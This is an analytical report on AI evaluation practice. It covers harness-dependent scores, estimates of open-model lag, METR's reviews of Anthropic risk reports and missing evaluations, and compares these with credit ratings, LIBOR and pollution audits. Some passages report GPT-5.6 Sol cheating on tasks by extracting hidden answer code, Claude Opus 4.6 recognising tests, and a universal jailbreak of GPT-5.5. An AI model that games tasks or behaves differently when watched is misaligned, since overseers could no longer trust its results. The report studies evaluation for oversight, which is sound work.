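The effort setting hardly affects the score with the adapter, but it changes the score by up to 45 points with the standard harness, perhaps because extra reasoning helps the model rebuild what it lost between moves. That can't fully explain the effect, since the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. At maximum effort, the test cost about $17,000 with the adapter and $26,000 without it.

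The standard score compares models using the same minimal interface, which ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to use to solve the games. The adapter score measures what a model can do with the memory features its maker built for it. The adapter score is more relevant to customers who can use those features and to anyone asking whether the model has the ability at all, because a thirty-point drop under the standard harness is poor evidence of a limit if the drop disappears with better memory.

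The choice of harness can also change which company is ahead. Mowshowitz reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard harness, which puts it ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. But ARC Prize's *Results*, a summary with one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

OpenAI had objected to the standard harness before. Its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the official test because the harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30%. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reran the test through its own interface and claimed to have beaten Opus 5. It argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup as well as the model. ARC Prize answered that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Both arguments are reasonable, since a common interface treats every company alike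 but can still penalize a model trained to rely on a different one. ARC Prize's policy is now to report the two conditions separately and label each.

The released o3 scored about 10% on FrontierMath when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, not the 25% that OpenAI had announced the previous December. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different set of the problems. OpenAI had also tested a different version of o3 in December. Outsiders couldn't tell how much each difference contributed to the gap. ARC Prize avoided this problem by running one model on the same games in both harnesses.

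### Two months behind, or ten

Policymakers often ask how far Chinese AI models trail American ones. Analysts usually estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones instead. The two questions overlap because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but analysts' answers vary widely.

Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the leading open-weight model was about three months behind. In October, Barry had given a figure twice as large in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post, separated public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers can't see. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart on a personal website, used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while Raschka used a different index.

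| Estimate | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Trend lines fitted to METR's time horizons | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
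| Barry | GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Some of this variation probably reflects real differences between skills. Epoch AI's two figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability, although one is an average over several months and the other describes a single model. Raschka's and Barry's figures are harder to compare because Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, did not release the model's weights until November, after Barry had written.

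The right figure depends on the decision. A business that wants a cheaper model for office work can use a general index. An official who wants to know when anyone will be able to download a model with today's best hacking abilities should use the cybersecurity figure, because a figure of three months would suggest that defenders have about half as long to prepare as they probably do.

Open-weight models may look closer to the frontier on public benchmarks than on private ones because they owe more of their public scores to training on the same or similar questions. If so, public benchmarks overstate how close they are. But the private benchmarks may also test different skills, and about 110 data points across 17 benchmarks are too few to rule that out.

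Even analysts who agree on the test can disagree about how far open models lag behind closed ones. Most of them, like Raschka, count back to the first closed model to score at least as high as the open model. Closed models improve in jumps, so a small difference in score can change the lag by months. Suppose the best closed model scored 300 in January and its successor scored 320 in June. An open model that scores 301 in September is three months behind, because the June model was the first to score that high. If it scores 299, it is eight months behind, because the January model had already passed that score.

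Estimates of the lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, vary widely. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and puts it 2.2 months behind. In the discussion under *How far behind are open models?*, the lag is five months if the model is matched with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, or eight to nine months if it is matched with Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro. One commenter there admits that some of the cut-offs are judgment calls.

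Analysts also have to choose the date on which they measure the gap between open and closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka measured the same gap 29 days later and got 93 days. The smaller number measures how close Moonshot came to the frontier, and the larger one measures how old the best downloadable abilities were in December. Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

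The analyses disagree on whether the gap has been shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the gap peaked at about ten months in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, and has since fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. A company lobbying for or against limits on Chinese AI could therefore find a chart that supports its position.

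### The same verdict for different reasons

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report is a subtler case, because both organizations thought the risk from misaligned models was low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, pointed out that Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in that report. METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

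Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its rating with eight claims, which rest mainly on three kinds of argument. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong abilities they could use covertly, and that it would very likely have noticed severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior in general. It also expects its safeguards to prevent much of the harm if a model is misaligned.

Jurkovic and colleagues accepted the rating mostly because the models' abilities were limited, but they still found the report "far from adequate". They were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

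These reasons matter because the next round of training will increase a model's abilities. In the following illustration, which uses invented numbers, each side multiplies three probabilities to get the chance of a catastrophe.

| | Company | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Model could cause a catastrophe if it tried | 10% | 1% |
| Model would try | 2% | 10% |
| Safeguards would fail to stop it | 25% | 50% |
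| Overall risk | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Overall risk once the model certainly has the ability | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 |

The company and the evaluator agree exactly on the risk from today's model. Once a new model certainly has the ability, though, the evaluator's estimate is ten times the company's, even if their other judgments stay the same. Someone who remembered only that both had called the risk low would be badly unprepared. Anthropic acknowledges a version of this problem, listing the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly as models get larger among the limitations of its assessment.

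People can also disagree about what a good test result proves. Suppose a well-aligned model would pass an alignment test 95% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 5% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that the model is aligned by 19. But a misaligned model that recognized the test might pass 80% of the time, in which case a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. Anthropic lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognize tests more often than it believes. Cotra similarly worries that training may only have taught models to do well on companies' alignment benchmarks.

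In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* agreed that the risk was low but disputed part of Anthropic's argument. METR objected more strongly to Anthropic's February 2026 argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. A simple scale from low to high risk cannot record an evaluator's view that a conclusion is unproven but not necessarily false.

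The disagreement in November mattered more in practice. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is supposed to show that stronger precautions may soon be necessary, so models can cross it while the present risk is still low. METR had much deeper access for this review than in October, but it acknowledged that much of the confidential evidence could be read in more than one way.

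### Who chooses between the findings

No organization has the authority to rule on these disagreements. There are proposals for arbitration and expert panels, but for now the people who use the findings choose which ones to believe or repeat.

Companies can quote the score that suits them. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said the model had saturated ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize published that score and the standard score of 62.7% on the same day, and repeated that saturating the test would not prove that a model had general intelligence. ARC Prize owns the test, but it can't make anyone quote both scores or accept its interpretation.

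Journalists also choose which estimates to report. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* focused on the gap between the two scores, a comparison that OpenAI had left out. Tom's Hardware based its headline about Chinese models on Mozilla's estimate alone. Someone who reads only one article like that won't learn from it that other estimates exist.

An arbitrator could do much to settle disputes over scores, even just by requiring people to name the harness, the index and the date. Disputes over risk would be harder to settle. Cotra points out that researchers have not agreed on how to test whether an AI system would try to escape human control, so an arbitrator would have no accepted standard to apply. A panel could still report how divided its members were and why, which would give the public more information than a one-word rating such as "low".

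When the dispute is about a company's own threshold, the company decides how to apply it. METR's published view of the July models may embarrass or persuade Anthropic, but METR cannot make Anthropic act as if those models had crossed the early warning line.

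## When evaluators do not report

In the summer of 2026, METR's results page had no time horizon for the recent models Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. The lack of a result for GPT-5.5 was a serious gap, because Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) described it as the best model available to the public when it came out in April. METR tells readers not to treat its results as "a complete record of the most capable models", since it may measure a release late or skip it. It gives priority to measurements that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, though it sometimes measures a model just to answer a research question or out of curiosity.

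METR's policy is to publish once a model is public and METR has an estimate it trusts. When a public model has no published estimate, readers therefore can't tell whether METR never started an evaluation, hasn't finished, or finished and didn't trust the result.

### Too few people and too little time

A time-horizon evaluation consists of about 1,000 runs, which in theory should take a day. The work METR's staff do around the runs extends that to a week or more, so extra computing power wouldn't help much. METR is well funded and was hiring heavily early in the year, so it probably lacks suitable people more than money.

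Other testers have the staff but get too little time with the model. Some told Axios that they now had days instead of weeks to test a model before its release. Testers often share a single connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limits, so they can't finish a large evaluation before launch. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to companies granting access voluntarily, which means "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may also hesitate to announce that it ran out of time.

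The UK AI Security Institute reported a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards but could not report whether OpenAI had fixed it. The institute found that the model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours. In six hours, its testers also found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. But the institute could not properly test the final configuration, and OpenAI released the model anyway. The fix may well work, but the public has only OpenAI's statements as evidence.

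### Tests that stop giving an answer

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to set an upper limit on the abilities of Claude Mythos 5 using 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, and METR could not set a limit. METR still judged that the model was roughly on trend and probably could not fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Because the test alone could no longer support that judgement, METR relied on past trends and a little extra evidence from Anthropic.

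Anthropic had run into the same problem in February. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model had roughly reached the scores above which benchmarks could no longer easily show that it was unable to replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic instead relied mainly on general impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could fully automate such a job, although some thought a powerful enough harness might bring it close. These employees know the job well, but they work for the company that wanted to release the model.

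Harder tests can be very expensive. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that such flaws can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, partly because the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them. At those prices, twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the work of writing the tests.

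Cheating by a model can also make a result inconclusive. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR warned that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such runs. Suppose a model passes eight of ten long tasks but cheats on four of the eight. Its success rate is 80% if cheating counts as passing, 40% if it counts as failing, and 67% if the evaluator discards those runs.

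Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 for the system card that Anthropic published in February, but gave no formal assessment. It received early versions of the model on 24 and 26 January. In preliminary tests it found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo gave no assessment because it thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop. It stated that its testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

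The UK institute faced a similar difficulty with the same model but published a result. In three working days it found no case in which the model sabotaged safety research. The model mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier models. But when the institute showed the model two conversations and asked which one was a test, the model was right 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The institute warned that the model might behave differently outside tests. Both choices are defensible, because the institute gave readers more information and Apollo left less room for misunderstanding.

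### Secrecy, priorities and politics

Confidentiality terms can prevent an evaluator from publishing finished work. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. They approved it, and nothing suggests they suppressed a finding, but the same terms would have let them withhold an embarrassing one. A company can also redact part of a report, as Anthropic did in November.

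An evaluator may also decide that its old work matters less now. Apollo, for example, argues that pre-release tests come too late to catch the worst risks. If it moves staff to testing models during training, it may do more useful work but contribute fewer results to system cards. METR has started studying how models are likely to behave and whether they tamper with tests, and this work probably competes for staff with measuring time horizons.

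Government institutes also depend on politicians. In April 2026 Transformer relayed reports that Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, would become director of CAISI, the US government's testing center. The Commerce Department had reportedly chosen Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, but dropped him during onboarding. Transformer did not link this to any missing evaluation. But a new director can change which models the center tests and what it publishes, and outsiders would struggle to tell a change of policy from an ordinary delay.

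### How missing results mislead

A trend line fitted only to measured models can be wrong even if every measurement is right. Suppose two companies each release a model at months 0, 6, 12 and 18. The stronger company's models have horizons of 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, and the weaker company's have half that, so the true doubling time is six months. An evaluator measures all four models from the first two rounds but has time for only one in each later round.

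| Models measured in the last two rounds | Apparent doubling time | Forecast wait for a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6.0 months | 20 months |
| Only the stronger | 5.0 months | 17 months |
| Only the weaker | 7.5 months | 33 months |

The forecasts start from the longest horizon measured in the last round. Progress will look too fast if an evaluator picks the most impressive releases to measure, and too slow if it can't measure the strongest models because of saturation or late access. The second error is larger here because the forecasts also start from a weaker model than they should.

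METR's randomized trial of how much AI speeds up programmers had a similar bias. Some developers declined to take part, or kept some work out of it, because they expected AI to speed that work up. METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than the raw data suggested, and it now considers the method unreliable.

People can also mistake a missing result for a clean one. The forum essay *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* says that Apollo's failure to assess Opus 4.6 was "Treated as a Non-Event". This is unfair as a description of Anthropic's disclosure, since the system card includes Apollo's full statement and its warning. It applies better to the release process, where the missing assessment apparently changed nothing.

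A summary can also easily leave out Apollo's warning. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's sabotage risk report on the model, restates Anthropic's claim that its alignment assessment had "found no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals". The claim lists external testing among the assessment's sources, and the UK institute's tests offer it some support. But "found no evidence" would also be true of a test that nobody ran, so a reader who hadn't seen the system card might count Apollo as another evaluator that had looked and found nothing.

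Nobody can apply a contract or rule that names a single source when that source has no result. Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours, for example, was beyond what METR's old suite could reliably measure. Without the tasks METR added in November, nobody could have graded the forecast properly. Cotra lost nothing by waiting, but a company that had promised a supplier a bonus once METR measured a 24-hour horizon could have kept the money however good the models became.

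### What happens when no verdict comes

Every rule that relies on an evaluator has a default for silence, even if nobody wrote one down. There are four main possibilities.

| If no verdict comes | Who bears most of the risk | Where it applies now |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The public | The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI; the EU code, after a failed search for evaluators |
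| Stop | The developer, and customers who have to wait | No American law in force |
| Keep the last value | Anyone who relies on a figure that is out of date | Some public trackers; in part, the EU code |
| Use a named substitute | Whichever side does worse under the substitute | Apparently none of these laws or policies |

Letting a release proceed without a report is reasonable when the evaluator is too busy. But it gives a developer little reason to provide early access, since an evaluator who runs out of time can't object. A rule that blocked the release until the evaluator reported would give the developer a strong reason to help the evaluator finish. However, that rule would have blocked all three models on METR's list, perhaps only because METR lacked staff. It would also let a government block a company's release by underfunding the government's own testing institute.

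Some arrangements let a company proceed but place extra demands on it because of the uncertainty, as the EU code does when a company can't find a qualified evaluator. Anthropic went further on one point when it released Claude Opus 4.5. Because it had become hard to tell whether a model had crossed the company's threshold for automated research, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report, to the standard required above the threshold, for every model more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic therefore bore the burden of the doubt, although it could still release the models. In Illinois, a missing audit will break the law from 2028, but it won't take a model off the market.

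Public trackers commonly keep the last reported value. TakeoverBench, which tracks dangerous AI abilities, has shown a 55% score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a note that the score was six months old. The note matters because a six-month-old figure for the frontier time horizon would be about three times too short at METR's latest doubling rate. The EU code's exception for models at least as safe as an earlier one also carries an old result forward, but it requires the company to argue that the old verdict still holds, which is better than assuming it.

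Naming a substitute requires a fallback clause, a rule written in advance for what replaces the missing figure. Lenders learned the value of such clauses when LIBOR, an interest rate used in many loans, ended. The clause should specify who declares the source unavailable, how long to wait first, and how to convert one source's numbers into the other's. Polymarket's contracts at least provided for an outage of Arena's leaderboard, but an outage is easier to recognize than an evaluator's delay.

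Converting index scores into time horizons is probably the hardest part. One reconstruction from the Epoch Capabilities Index that Naam cites put the frontier at 26.7 hours on 1 September, at 80% success. In November METR measured about the same length on its new tasks, but at 50% success, where horizons are normally several times longer. The tasks differ, so this doesn't prove the reconstruction wrong. But two parties who had agreed to "a 24-hour horizon" without specifying the conversion could both claim to have won.

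The fairest default also depends on who is responsible for the missing report. If a developer gave access two days before launch, it should bear the consequences of an unfinished test. If it offered full access months ahead and every qualified evaluator was busy, blocking its model would punish it for a shortage it didn't create. The EU code partly makes this distinction by excusing only companies that started looking for evaluators early enough. A company that finds an evaluator still has to give it enough time and access to reach a verdict.

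## Precedents from credit ratings, interest-rate benchmarks and auditing

Investors, governments and regulators in other fields have also relied on a few outside judges, and some of the results are well documented. American financial rules depended on a few credit rating agencies, and the interest on trillions of dollars of loans depended on a rate that a few banks estimated each morning. Governments changed their laws to rise in a World Bank ranking. In Gujarat, India, polluting factories had been choosing and paying their own auditors, and researchers ran a randomized experiment on those auditors.

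### How credit ratings entered American rules

A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. Grades from AAA down to BBB− count as investment grade, and anything lower is speculative. Rating agencies first sold these grades to investors as opinions. In 1936 American bank regulators gave them legal force by barring banks from buying bonds that the agencies rated as speculative in their manuals.

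In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using credit ratings to set how much capital brokers had to hold against possible losses. A broker could hold less against a highly rated bond, so the SEC had to specify whose ratings counted. Its staff accepted Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch because investors across the country already used them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The SEC added four more agencies by 2000 but never explained how an agency could qualify.

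Other rules for banks, insurers and pension funds came to depend on the same ratings. A company that wanted to sell bonds to these investors therefore needed a rating from a recognized agency, whether or not anyone found it informative. American AI laws have not made sales depend on recognized evaluators in this way.

### Issuer-pays before 2008

Credit rating agencies originally charged investors for their ratings. In the early 1970s they began charging the issuers of the bonds instead, partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, describe the resulting conflict. Investors want accurate ratings, but the issuers who pay for them want favorable ones, which make borrowing cheaper.

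A credit rating agency with thousands of corporate clients loses little by offending one of them. Agencies had more to lose with mortgage securities, because a few investment banks put together large numbers of them. A bank could ask several agencies how they would rate a planned security and then hire the most generous. Moody's revenue grew from $457 million in 1997 to almost $2.3 billion in 2007. The commission that Congress set up to investigate the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating.

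Fees do not explain all of this, since the agencies' models also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies suggesting that business interests did affect ratings. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its business-oriented rating team. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

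### What section 939A removed

Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. Section 939A required every federal agency to identify where its regulations relied on credit ratings and replace those references with its own standard of creditworthiness. Banks, for example, now have to judge for themselves whether a borrower has adequate capacity to repay. The SEC was still removing references to ratings in 2023.

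Section 939A did not ban ratings, change who pays for them or affect private contracts. The newsletter Open Banker complains that the investment rules of mutual funds, pension plans and insurers still routinely require a rating from S&P or Moody's, even when another recognized agency has rated the bond. The three large agencies' share of outstanding ratings fell from 98.8% in 2007 to 94.2% at the end of 2023, according to the SEC (2025).

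| Agency | Share of all ratings, end of 2023 | Share excluding government debt |
|---|---|---|
| S&P | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Moody's | 31.7% | 25.8% |
| Fitch | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| Seven others | 5.8% | 21.4% |

The second column better reflects competition for companies' business, because about three-quarters of all ratings are for government debt, including large numbers of local bonds. The three large agencies have 91% of the American market by revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service. The *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024*, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, puts their British share at about 92%. The only agency it lists that charges investors has 1.9% of the market.

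Issuers still paid for their own credit ratings after the financial crisis, but the SEC now examines the rating agencies every year. AI evaluators have no comparable inspector. In 2013, SEC examiners found that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own rating methods (Carrier Management, 2013). The SEC later found that a small agency rewarded analysts for working quickly, regardless of the quality of their ratings.

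Another SEC rule would be hard to apply to AI. A credit rating agency may not rate a client that supplies 10% or more of its annual net revenue, and in March 2026 the SEC refused to give the agency Egan-Jones a temporary exemption, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026). An agency funded entirely by client fees needs at least 11 clients to comply. An evaluator paid only by the half-dozen leading AI developers would break the rule even if it charged them all equally.

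### The growth of a third agency

Policymakers had long hoped that competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the growth of Fitch, which issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in the typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Because Fitch grew faster in some industries than others, Becker and Milbourn could check whether S&P and Moody's changed their ratings more where they faced more competition.

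Their ratings became more generous in those industries and less useful for predicting both the interest rates that bonds would pay and which companies would default. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

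One explanation is that an agency protects its reputation because it expects to earn money from it later. A new competitor reduces those future earnings, which makes a generous rating today more tempting. Issuers may also have used Fitch to put pressure on the other two agencies. Becker and Milbourn found that companies' accounts predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew, which suggests that default was not harder to predict there.

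Later research is mixed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, adjusted for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. HKUST's *Market Power and Credit Ratings Globally and Japan* (2023) describes international research that supports the earlier result, finding that S&P's ratings of Japanese companies rose relative to its ratings elsewhere after the SEC recognized a Japanese competitor. For government debt, the effect seems to depend on the competitor. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* finds that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did.

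Competition among evaluators can lower standards when companies choose who evaluates them, though it doesn't always. In AI, evaluators' need for access to models could create the same pressure to lower standards as their need for fees.

Credit ratings are also easier to check than judgments about catastrophic AI risk. Thousands of companies issue bonds and some default, so researchers can eventually check whether the ratings were right, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. A bond's terms usually stay fixed after an agency rates it, while developers keep changing their models. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators should reassess a model whenever its developer releases an updated version.

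### LIBOR and the contracts that outlived it

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was supposed to measure what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Each morning a panel of banks estimated what such a loan would cost them. For most of LIBOR's history, the administrator discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest. Lenders used the result to set rates on mortgages, company loans and financial contracts. By the end of 2020, the dollar version alone was used to calculate payments on sums totaling more than $200 trillion.

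The panel banks also held contracts whose value depended on LIBOR. Suppose 16 banks submitted estimates, so that the middle eight determined the rate. If one of those eight raised its estimate by 0.04 percentage points and stayed in the middle group, LIBOR rose by 0.005 points. On $100 billion of three-month contracts, that is worth $1.25 million. In 2012 American and British authorities fined Barclays about $450 million. Its traders had asked for submissions that favored their positions, and during the financial crisis the bank had submitted low estimates to avoid looking weak. Other large banks later paid bigger fines. (In 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction of the best-known trader, Tom Hayes, because the judge had misdirected the jury.)

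LIBOR also had a problem that honest submissions could not fix, because banks had largely stopped making the loans it was supposed to measure. In 2017 Andrew Bailey, who then led the FCA, pointed out that for one currency and loan length, the panel banks had made only 15 qualifying transactions in 2016. They still had to submit an estimate every working day. METR's time horizon has a milder form of this weakness, since METR had to estimate how long most of its longest tasks take people.

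Bailey announced that the FCA would stop pressing banks to submit estimates after 2021. The main dollar rates continued until 30 June 2023, which gave lenders and borrowers almost six years to prepare. Many contracts had fallback clauses, but these were usually written for cases where LIBOR was missing for a few days. Some required the parties to ask banks for quotes, which the banks had no duty to provide. Others kept the last published value, which would have turned a variable-rate loan into a fixed-rate one. Three-month dollar LIBOR ended at about 5.5%, so a borrower with such a clause would have kept paying that rate after market rates fell in 2024.

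An industry body wrote a better clause for derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Thousands of firms adopted the clause, which replaced dollar LIBOR with SOFR, a rate calculated from actual overnight loans backed by US government debt. Because SOFR is usually lower, the clause added the median difference between the two rates over the previous five years. This was 0.26161 percentage points for three-month loans. Leaving it out would have saved the borrower about $26,000 a year on a $10 million loan, at the lender's expense. The adjustment became fixed in March 2021, so neither side could argue for a different one later.

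Some contracts had no workable fallback and were hard to amend. Changing a bond's terms, for example, might require the consent of every holder. In March 2022 Congress passed the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act for such contracts. The law voided fallback clauses that relied on LIBOR's own past values or on polling banks. If no usable fallback remained, it substituted a rate based on SOFR, with the same kind of adjustment, and protected people from lawsuits for using that rate. It did not change contracts that already named a clear alternative, such as a bank's prime lending rate.

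An evaluator's figure would be harder to replace than LIBOR was. LIBOR and SOFR are both interest rates, and the five-year adjustment drew on more than a thousand daily comparisons, whereas METR's January revision re-estimated only 14 models on both the old and new tasks. A test can also become saturated within months, far too quickly for a legislature to fix the contracts that use it. However, METR has no known financial stake in contracts that depend on its time horizon, so the conflict of interest that corrupted LIBOR does not apply to it in the same way. Epoch AI's investments in AI stocks are slightly closer to that conflict.

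### The World Bank's Doing Business index

From 2003 the World Bank published Doing Business, a yearly comparison of how easily companies could operate in different countries. The Bank asked local lawyers, accountants and officials how much time and money a standard imaginary company would need to register, get electricity or enforce a contract. By the last edition, it was using their answers to rank 190 economies.

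Governments set targets for their place in the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered Russia's government to raise the country from 120th place to 20th by 2018. India aimed for the top 50 and climbed from 142nd to 63rd in five years. An American aid agency, the Millennium Challenge Corporation, used some of the ranking's data to decide which countries could receive grants.

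Some of the reforms probably helped businesses, but a government could also raise its rank by improving only what the Bank measured. India's score came from Delhi and Mumbai, so faster permits in those two cities could improve the country's rank even if nothing changed elsewhere. Similarly, training a model on problems close to a benchmark's can raise its score without improving its performance on other problems.

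In August 2020 the Bank paused the index after employees reported irregularities in the data. Its review found errors affecting four countries:

| Country and edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | 62 | 63 |
| United Arab Emirates, 2020 | 16 | 16 |
| Azerbaijan, 2020 | 34 | 28 |

The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In September 2021 the firm reported that staff had changed China's data under pressure from aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and from its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva. At the time of the changes, the Bank was seeking support from its member countries, including China, for a capital increase. Georgieva, who by then led the International Monetary Fund, denied acting improperly. The Fund's board found that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had, and kept her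 in office. The Bank discontinued Doing Business on the day it released the firm's report.

The changes to China's data had gone uncorrected for almost three years. Outsiders could not have found them by rechecking the survey, because the Bank kept individual answers confidential. The correction therefore depended on employees willing to report colleagues. The Bank did not publish a successor, Business Ready, until October 2024. It covered 50 economies and gave no overall rank, so it could not be used to check whether a government had met its old target.

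The comparison fits government testing institutes better than METR. The Bank's member governments own it and supply its capital. A government hoping for AI investment might put similar pressure on its own institute. Outsiders can also check some AI results more easily than those of a confidential survey, because they can run a released model on public tasks.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

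Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the rules limited each audit team to 15 factories a year, required audit firms to leave a client after three years, and let the regulator ban auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant would cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

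The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 factories over two years. They randomly chose about half of the factories for the reform and left the rest under the usual system. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
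- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks.

To measure false reporting under both systems, the engineers also made unannounced checks at ordinary factories near the end of the second year. The contrast was clearest for particles in chimney smoke, where auditors at ordinary factories reported 93% of readings as within the legal limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it.

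| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of "within the limit" results in audits over repeat checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come only from choosing better auditors.

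About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the factories under the reform was lower than at the others by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the readings vary. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits, but they warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

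The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when auditors began receiving bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The changes probably reinforce one another. For example, if factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would help auditors win business even with repeat checks.

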